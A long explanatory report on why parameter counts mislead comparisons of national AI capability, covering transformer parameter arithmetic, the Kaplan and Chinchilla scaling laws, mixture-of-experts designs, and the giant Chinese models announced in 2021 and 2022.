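# Why parameter counts mislead assessments of rival nations' AI capabilities

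## What is a parameter count, and why is it used to rank nations?

The parameter count of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the number of adjustable values inside it. Training sets these values, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The largest models now have trillions of parameters. Companies and governments tend to put the figure near the top of their launch announcements, and many readers take it as a measure of the country's strength in AI.

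People most often rank nations by parameter count when they compare the United States and China. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes a contest over AI that will "shape the global balance of power for decades". People who believe this want to know which country is ahead, and model size looks like a way to tell.

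### What the number counts

Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results along with a constant called a bias. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4, computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) + 4 = 2. A fixed function then usually reshapes that result before the next layer gets it. This unit has three parameters, the two weights and the bias. A toy network with two inputs, three such units in the middle and one output unit has 13 parameters, nine in the middle layer and four in the output unit (three weights and a bias). Many people say "weights" when they mean all the parameters.

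Large language models do the same kind of arithmetic in a more elaborate arrangement called the transformer. Its parameter count depends almost entirely on two choices, the number of layers and the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the count as roughly 12 × layers × width². GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives about 174 billion. The published figure is 175 billion, and most of the difference is the table that converts text into numbers, which the formula leaves out.

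The developer picks the parameter count before training starts. At that point the network is full of random values and can do nothing useful, but it has exactly as many parameters as the finished model. The parameter count therefore doesn't measure what the model gains from training.

Training starts with text, which the developer cuts into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan and colleagues turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then turn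 the text predictor into a useful assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on worked examples and human feedback, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Post-training changes the values of a model's parameters but normally not their number, so two models of identical size can behave very differently. Bengio and colleagues judge that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from size alone.

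Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It grows roughly with the number of parameters the model uses per token multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. A large model trained on little text may therefore have used less compute than a small model trained on a lot.

Researchers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and a score. To find out how big the model is, they need either the developer's word or a copy of it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters exactly. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most such releases leave out the training pipeline and the data, so outsiders often can't verify what went into the model.

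### Total and active parameters

A dense model such as GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token, so it has only one parameter count.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has a total parameter count, which covers everything it stores, and an active count, which covers only the parameters it uses for any one token. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the memory needed to run such a model depends on the total, while the computation per token depends on the active count. The guide also rates Mixtral about equal in quality to Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta. Mixtral's "size" could therefore be given as 47, 13 or 70 billion, depending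 on whether the question is about memory, computation or performance.

Announcements usually lead with the total parameter count. South Korea's A.X K2, which its developers built for the government's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project, has 688 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. Its total is about four times GPT-3's 175 billion, but it uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the main change in scale from the previous version as an increase from 192 to 256 experts. This added capacity and raised the total considerably, but the active count stayed at 33 billion.

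### How size became the headline number

For a few years, parameter count did track progress. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, which followed two years later (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*), had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recounts that GPT-3 could do tasks it had never explicitly trained on after seeing a few examples or none, an ability mostly absent in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The report also included a chart, adapted from OpenAI's paper, in which accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size.

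OpenAI trained every model on that chart with the same design and the same data, changing only the size and, with it, the compute. Under those conditions, larger models are consistently better. The chart must have looked close to conclusive to a policymaker in 2021, but those conditions don't hold when comparing a Chinese model with an American one, since the two will differ in data, methods and post-training as well as size.

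Research also linked size to performance. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly with size, by about 5 per cent for each doubling. They advised developers with more compute to use most of it on larger models, though later work revised that advice. Headlines usually report only size, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote of size, data and compute that "For optimal performance all three factors must be scaled up in tandem."

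Parameter counts are also used for more mundane reasons. A parameter count is a single number that a developer can announce without running any test, and it usually goes up from one release to the next. Benchmark results come in dozens and often disagree. The Australian company Trellis Data launched a model called Agentaus 1, claiming that it had 220 billion parameters and ranked 43rd in the world among foundation models. The parameter count was a definite claim, but the company did not identify the benchmark behind the ranking, according to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*.

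Parameter counts have the advantage of being easy to check, but only for open-weight models. The leading American developers keep their best models closed and seldom publish their sizes. Erdil had to infer the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its serving speed and price. The result was about 200 billion parameters, which Erdil warned could easily be off by a factor of two. A table that ranks Chinese and American models by size is therefore likely to compare known counts with rough estimates.

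Some news coverage still treats parameter counts as a measure of AI capability. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026), published on 19 June 2026 in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, stated that parameters "serve as a primary measure of an AI's capabilities". The article presented trillion-parameter models as the way Chinese companies were trying to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. It put Anthropic's top two models at "trillions of parameters" without naming who made the estimate. It also listed Alibaba among the developers past the trillion mark, and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Eleven days later, the newspaper again ranked models by size in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026), which covered a 1.6-trillion-parameter release.

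State media use the same measure, with slightly less conviction. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) put "trillion-parameter open-weight models" in its headline in July and led with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Further down, the article says that Kimi K3 "does not rely on parameter expansion alone", credits a gain in computing efficiency, and reports that the model placed third on an independent evaluator's tests, behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Its case for the model's quality rests on the efficiency gain and the test result rather than the parameter count.

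Scholars have used the measure with more care. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Many worked only in Chinese and were hard to compare directly with Western models, so the paper uses size as "a rough proxy for performance". By that proxy, China had caught up quickly. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion, both more than GPT-3.

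Then come the qualifications. The race for size cooled, Ding and Xiao write, once the British laboratory DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that more training data may matter as much as more parameters. They thought the press had overhyped WuDao 2.0, the most famous Chinese giant of 2021. And they found models that had gone short of compute. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, at about 22 per cent of the compute that went into GPT-3, so the larger model had much the smaller training run. Direct tests also cut across the size ranking. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, with only 10 billion parameters, set a record on SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark on which GPT-3 had not beaten the best specialised models. (The comparison is not quite like for like, since GPT-3 worked from a handful of examples in its prompt.)

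### From a model to a nation

Nobody cares about a rival's parameter count for its own sake. The number matters because people draw a conclusion from it about the country, and they get there in three steps, usually without spelling them out:

1. A model with a large parameter count is a capable model.
2. A capable model comes from a capable developer.
3. A capable developer means a capable nation.

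Each of the three steps is plausible, but each can fail. If each held 80% of the time, which is a fairly generous assumption, and independently of the others, all three would hold only about half the time.

Even among models released in the same year, a larger model isn't always more capable. K2-Horizon, an open-weight model from November 2026, has 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. By its developers' own results in *K2-Horizon* (2026), it is the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most tests of coding and of agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools). All but one of the models in the comparison activate more parameters. K2-Horizon trailed on advanced scientific problems, in places by a wide margin, so the results don't show that size is worthless. The evidence from Kimi K3 is less clear. It was the largest open-weight model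 in the world at its release, and a joint British and American government assessment found it well behind the leading American models at cyberattack tasks (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). But the developers of those American models haven't disclosed their sizes, so they may be larger still.

A developer can also produce a strong model that it could not have built unaided. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs an existing model to learn from. A model that nearly matches the leading ones may therefore partly reflect the abilities of the leading developers. Public models may also understate a developer's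 abilities, because companies use some systems internally that outsiders never see.

Besides a good laboratory, a nation needs computing power, skilled people and the ability to use the models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems. Having a leading developer does not guarantee access to its models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and for a while American businesses could not use them either. A country with no frontier laboratory, on the other hand, can download an open-weight model from abroad and run it on its own machines, which is one of the hedges that Woodward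 and Rogoyski recommend to smaller states.

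## How do size, data and training compute combine in pretraining?

Getting from a parameter count to a nation's standing takes three steps, and researchers have studied the first, from a large model to a capable one, most closely. Most of that work concerns pretraining, where a developer chooses the model's size and the number of training tokens. Those two choices largely determine the training compute, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a bigger model on less text.

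### The compute rule

For a dense model, the relationship is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues did. To predict one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works back through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, or four per parameter, for a total of six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

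The rule leaves out some minor computation, such as a part that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in full for six models. Their totals ranged from 1 per cent below the rule's estimate to 10 per cent above it.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule applies to the active parameter count. Using the total overestimates the compute, by a factor of ten or more for some recent models.

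### Why two scaling laws recommended different sizes

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. The error is usually measured as the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent (e⁻²). Better predictions lower the loss, but it can't fall to zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

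Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, varying the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D, from 22 million to 23 billion) and the shape of the network, which made little difference. The loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076 when data was plentiful and to D^−0.095 when data was the limit. Larger models also learned more from each token, so training a small model for a long time looked wasteful. The researchers concluded that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on less than twice as much text.

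Other developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, the Israeli model Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, then picked out the size that had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
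- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley, with the best model at the bottom.
- They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs.

For training compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46, depending on the estimation method, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model built to test it.

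Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mostly to the learning rate, which sets how far the algorithm moves the parameters at each step. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the loss improves as it comes down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took the results for shorter training from partway through the long runs, when the learning rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it is. The best model for a small budget therefore looked smaller than it was, and the best size seemed to climb steeply as compute grew. The earlier study also included many models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The relationship between compute and the best size bends somewhat as models grow, so a line drawn through small models gives the wrong size for large ones.

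The DeepMind team also tested the two recommendations. The recommended model size for a training budget of 10²¹ operations was about 4.7 billion parameters under the earlier law and about 2.8 billion under the new one. The team trained both models, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and Megatron-Turing NLG

The larger test used the compute budget of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

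The table compares the two with GPT-3 and with Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The compute column uses the rule of 6. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, HellaSwag tests common sense, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The scores are the percentages Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (operations) | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
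|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9 | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | – | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6 | 80.8 | 83.7 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4 per cent.

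The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text. In a smaller experiment, the changes to the algorithm improved results on their own, so they probably account for part of the gap, but no full-size run isolated their effect. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

Megatron-Turing NLG is an American example of a large model trained on too little data. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) presented it as the largest model of its kind and reported record results on several language benchmarks. It was trained on only 270 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about that size needs 11 trillion, or about 40 times as many. It was a good model, but it had about 7.5 times Chinchilla's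 parameters, took about 1.5 times the compute, and still came out behind, mostly by a small margin (under one point on HellaSwag, though more than five on BoolQ). In the spring of 2022, anyone ranking countries by their largest dense model would have put the United States far ahead of Britain because of Megatron-Turing NLG.

Hoffmann and colleagues also calculated that a dense model of Gopher's size is the best choice only for a developer with about 17 times the compute used to train Gopher. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, the developer would need more than 200 times that compute. So if a developer in a country short of chips announces a giant dense model, the most likely explanation is that the model is undertrained.

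### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method produced a formula that anyone can use with a calculator:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the predicted loss. The 1.69 is the loss that no model could eliminate, because some of the text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having a limited number of training tokens.

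One hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 40 billion tokens, close to what Huawei did with PanGu-α. Another has 13 billion parameters and trains on 300 billion tokens.

| | 200 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.06 | 0.15 |
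| Penalty for limited data | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Predicted loss | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| Predicted loss, 2024 re-estimate | 2.15 | 2.10 |

The smaller model reaches a lower loss with about half the compute. The larger model has almost no size penalty left, so doubling its parameters to 400 billion would lower its loss by only about 0.01. Doubling its training tokens to 80 billion would lower its loss by about 0.08. Either change would double the training compute.

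The last row of the table is there because the published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a chart in the paper and fitted the same formula again. The published version fitted the points badly. One reason was rounding, since the exponent on D should have been about 0.285 instead of 0.28. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The published fit also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the way they had trained Chinchilla. The re-estimate gives about 20, in line with both:

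L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With these constants, the gap between the two models halves from 0.10 to 0.05, but their order stays the same. A gap of 0.05 can still matter, since the same formula predicts a gap of only about 0.03 between Gopher and Chinchilla, which scored 7.6 points apart on MMLU.

The re-estimate also shows how little the parameter count determines by itself. If the 200-billion-parameter model were trained on 4 trillion tokens instead of 40 billion, its predicted loss would fall from 2.15 to 1.92, but its announced parameter count would be the same.

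### Why developers trained far past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule optimises only for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers also have to pay to run the model once people use it. Each token that a model processes in use takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it trained on, running it has taken about as much compute as training it.

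Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute, but using it would take half as much per token, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A popular model can easily pass that point, so it makes sense to use more compute in training to get a smaller model.

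*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) works this out in full, using both compute and real costs. It concludes that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule implies. To check, the researchers trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality was still improving at that ratio. But it improved less than formulas fitted at ordinary ratios predict, so the 35-billion-parameter model above might need somewhat more text than calculated.

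Developers moved in this direction, though not all by the same amount. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, was trained on about 96 tokens per parameter, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released the same month, was trained on about 26. Qwen2-72B is less than a quarter of the size of Nemotron-4 340B, but the two were trained on fairly similar amounts of text (7 trillion and 9 trillion tokens).

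### Frontier models shrank, then grew again

This is a large part of why the best models became smaller in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI didn't publish the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but Erdil, then at Epoch AI, put it at 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated that the leading models of December 2024 were much smaller, with about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

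OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also produced text two to three times as fast as the intermediate GPT-4 Turbo. The lower price and higher speed suggested that GPT-4o was a much smaller model. Open-weight models gave firmer evidence that a smaller model could outperform the original GPT-4. The two best at the time, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), both scored above it on a combined index of benchmarks.

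Erdil gave several reasons for the shrinking:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made it worth training smaller models for longer.
- Developers switched from Kaplan and colleagues' law to the Chinchilla rule, which calls for smaller models at any large budget.
- They distilled large models into smaller ones. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably come about this way.
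- Reasoning models write out many tokens of working for each one that the user sees, so they need to be cheap and fast to run.
- Developers began to spend compute on generating training text with other models, which raises the compute behind a model without making it any bigger.

The second of these can only happen once, and Erdil expected demand to grow more slowly after the initial jump. Erdil therefore forecast that models would stop shrinking, giving an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 per cent chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

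Open-weight models have clearly grown since December 2024, when Erdil's example of a very large one was Llama 3.1 405B. By July 2026, according to Country News, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters each, Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion, and the Chinese company MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, and the 1.6 trillion figures are totals, so the number of parameters used per token will have grown much less than the totals.

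The American frontier is harder to follow. OpenAI tried a much larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5, which disappointed people when it came out in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed that summer. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as the exception and expects the growth to resume.

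We have only estimates of the sizes themselves. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models up to 1,400 factual questions, from easy to very obscure. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it must have stored the date to answer correctly. The number of such facts it knows therefore gives a rough idea of how many parameters it has. Li calibrated the method on 93 open-weight models of known size. The estimates have a 90 per cent range of about a factor of three in either direction.

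For the flagship models of 2025, Li's central estimates are 3.0 trillion parameters for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 2.0 trillion for both GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4, and 0.85 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the four are above 1.8 trillion, but two of them only just, and the range for GPT-5 runs from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Erdil's first forecast therefore probably came true, but the margin is too small to be sure. The evidence for it is stronger if we estimate GPT-4's size the same way. GPT-4 answered 68.6 per cent of the questions correctly, which corresponds to only about 0.6 trillion parameters on Li's curve, and all four newer models scored higher.

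The second forecast runs until 2028. Li's highest estimate for a model from 2026 is about 5.3 trillion parameters, for GPT-5.5 Pro, less than double the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So far, sizes are rising slowly enough for Erdil to be right.

Another method gives very different numbers. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how well models could supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and used the results to set a minimum size for each model. The minimum was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. These minimums are compatible with Li's estimates, but only because they are so loose. The method also gave a minimum of 111 billion for an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The central estimates are further apart, with Li's curve giving 2.2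 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and Nikolić's giving 122 billion, about 18 times fewer. Li's figure is probably nearer the truth, because Nikolić's curve is based only on dense models and tends to give sizes that are too low for mixture-of-experts models.

### What the scaling laws leave out

The formulas predict how well a model will predict text of the kind it trained on. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the formulas' constants depend on that text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens, so a loss of 2.0 on one company's Chinese text isn't equivalent to a loss of 2.0 on another company's English text. The balance between size and data seems to depend less on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a different collection of web pages and with computer code, and in both cases the best size grew at about the same rate as the data.

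The formulas don't account for the quality of the text. In D, a token of spam counts the same as a token from a physics textbook. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that more data would help only if the data was good, but they didn't test this. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a later study by Bi and colleagues, who found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data. If so, 20 tokens per parameter is specific to the data DeepMind used, and a developer with cleaner data could do well with fewer. The experiments also used little repeated text, so they are a poor guide for a country whose developers have run out of new text in their own language and must train on the same text several times.

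Lower loss also doesn't always mean greater skill. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting every kind of text in a large mixed collection, including mathematics, but it scored 32 per cent on MMLU's college mathematics questions, while Gopher scored 37. Finally, the formulas cover only pretraining, so they leave out any skills that a developer teaches the model in post-training.

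## What became of the giant models announced in 2021 and 2022?

According to the Chinchilla rule, a developer who trains a giant model on little text wastes most of its parameters. Several Chinese laboratories did roughly this in 2021 and 2022. Their models ranged from slightly larger than GPT-3 to about 80 times its size, and much of the press took the announcements as a sign that China was overtaking the United States. The largest were mixture-of-experts models, a design that lets a developer greatly increase the total parameter count with very little extra training compute.

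### How a model gets to a trillion parameters

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The first, called attention, lets a token draw on the other tokens in the passage. The second is a small network that processes each token separately and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these small networks, called experts, instead of one. The experts all have the same shape but different weights.

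Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *M6-T*, which describes Alibaba's first trillion-parameter model, set out what happens when a token reaches such a layer:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Alibaba's models).
2. A router, which is a small grid of weights, turns that list into a probability for each expert.
3. The router picks the k experts with the highest probabilities. In 2021, k was usually one or two.
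4. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the ones with higher probabilities.

Suppose there are four experts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The router picks the first two, and Yang and colleagues' formula rescales their probabilities into weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to one. The layer's output is 0.55 times the first expert's output plus 0.45 times the second's. The other two experts do not process this token and are not trained on it.

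Some experts would receive more tokens than others, so developers cap the number that each one processes. If a batch has T tokens and each goes to k of N experts, an even split gives each expert kT/N tokens. Alibaba set the cap 25 per cent above that, and tokens that arrive when an expert is full skip it. The layer's maximum computation is therefore N × 1.25 × kT/N = 1.25kT. N cancels out, so doubling the number of experts doubles their parameters but leaves the computation unchanged.

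M6-T has 24 layers with 960 experts in each, and each expert has about 43.5 million parameters. Together the experts have just over a trillion parameters, which is nearly the whole model. A token that visits one expert per layer uses only about 1.2 billion parameters, including those for attention. With 96 experts per layer, the model would have had about 100 billion parameters, and each token would have taken the same amount of computation, because adding experts mostly increases the memory needed.

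The extra parameters do help. Yang and colleagues compared models with 100 billion, 250 billion and a trillion parameters that needed similar computation, and the larger ones predicted their training text better. They also cite earlier work in which mixture-of-experts models did much better than dense models that used the same compute. But a mixture-of-experts model does worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, according to Tsinghua KEG (2022), the university research group behind WuDao. So the performance of a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model falls between what its active count and its total would suggest.

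Sending each token to more experts also helps, but this does take more compute. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on image captions using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Their smallest model had a perplexity of 9.72 with one expert per token, 8.77 with two and 8.28 with four.

### Alibaba's M6-T and M6-10T

M6-T learned from pairs of images and Chinese text. Alibaba trained it on 480 NVIDIA V100 chips, while Google's comparable models had used 2,048 cores on its own TPU chips. Yang and colleagues stopped training after 30,000 steps, citing limited computing resources and unstable systems and hardware. Each step covered 3,840 examples of at most about 144 tokens, so the model saw at most about 17 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. If the router sent each token to one expert and divided the tokens evenly, each expert had at most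 about 17 million tokens from which to learn 43.5 million parameters.

The team judged the trillion-parameter version only by how well it predicted its training data. The largest version tested on image captioning had about 10 billion parameters.

Five months later the same group announced a model ten times larger. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, describe how they trained 10 trillion parameters on 512 V100 chips in about ten days. There are 10,240 experts in each of 48 layers. The chips could not hold all that, so the team would have had to keep moving parameters in and out of slower memory, at about 180 seconds a step. They got around this with a two-stage method that they called "Pseudo-to-Real":

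- In the "pseudo" stage, all 48 layers share one layer's parameters. The model does the full computation but stores only about 209 billion distinct parameters, and each step takes 14 seconds.
- In the "real" stage, the team gives every layer its own copy of the shared parameters and continues training, so that the copies can drift apart.

At the switch, the parameter count jumps from about 209 billion to 10 trillion, but the model's answers don't change because its 48 layers are still identical. Lin and colleagues write that without further training, the large model is equivalent to the small one.

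The further training was brief. If the two step times held throughout the 15,000-step run, ten days left room for only about 4,000 steps in the real stage. Lin and colleagues don't give a token total, but it would be at most about 9 billion at the stated batch size and M6-T's example length.

They did show that the method saves time. Given the same training time, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in two stages reached a perplexity of 23.6 on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 26.8 for one trained normally. Even after longer training, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was slightly worse at summarising text than Alibaba's 350-million-parameter model, and the team left this for future work. They tested the 10-trillion-parameter model only on how well it predicted text from their own training collection, and wrote that it was still open whether the lower error would carry over to practical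 tasks.

### WuDao 2.0

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-sponsored laboratory, unveiled WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) called the launch the latest signal of China's ambition to lead the world in AI, and noted that the model had more parameters than Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion. AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021) made the same comparison, which is reasonable because both are mixture-of-experts models. Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0* went further, calling the model "China's Answer To GPT-3. Only Better" in its headline. Tsinghua University, whose professor Tang Jie led the project, also presented WuDao 2.0 as the world's largest natural-language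 AI model.

Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0 was a family of models, while the coverage implied that it was a single system that could do everything from writing text to folding proteins. The family included a language model with an 11-billion-parameter dense version and a 198-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version, and a 4-billion-parameter image generator called CogView. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so nobody outside the project could assess it properly.

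Tsinghua KEG wrote in 2022 that the team had started from a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. To reach 1.75 trillion parameters that way, the team must have repeated about three quarters of the dense model 480 times. If each token went to one expert, the model used roughly 5 billion parameters per token, and GPT-3 used about 35 times as many.

Ding and Xiao warn that WuDao's scores on some benchmarks may not be comparable with GPT-3's, because the two teams may have worded their prompts differently. Tang was more direct in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), the transcript of a podcast interview with the journalist Craig Smith. He said the team hadn't compared WuDao with GPT-3 at all, because it couldn't get access to GPT-3. The team had compared its image generation with OpenAI's DALL-E and scored better, but it used CogView, a model with 4 billion parameters,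 so no test supported the "Only Better" claim.

Tang also said that the largest model was too expensive to host, so partner companies copied it onto hard disks and took it away. The public could use only the smaller models.

### BaGuaLu and the "brain-scale" model

BaGuaLu (April 2022) was a system for training very large mixture-of-experts models on one of China's new Sunway supercomputers. BAAI, Tsinghua, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab developed it. Its two headline numbers were 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters, the second of which is roughly the number of connections in a human brain.

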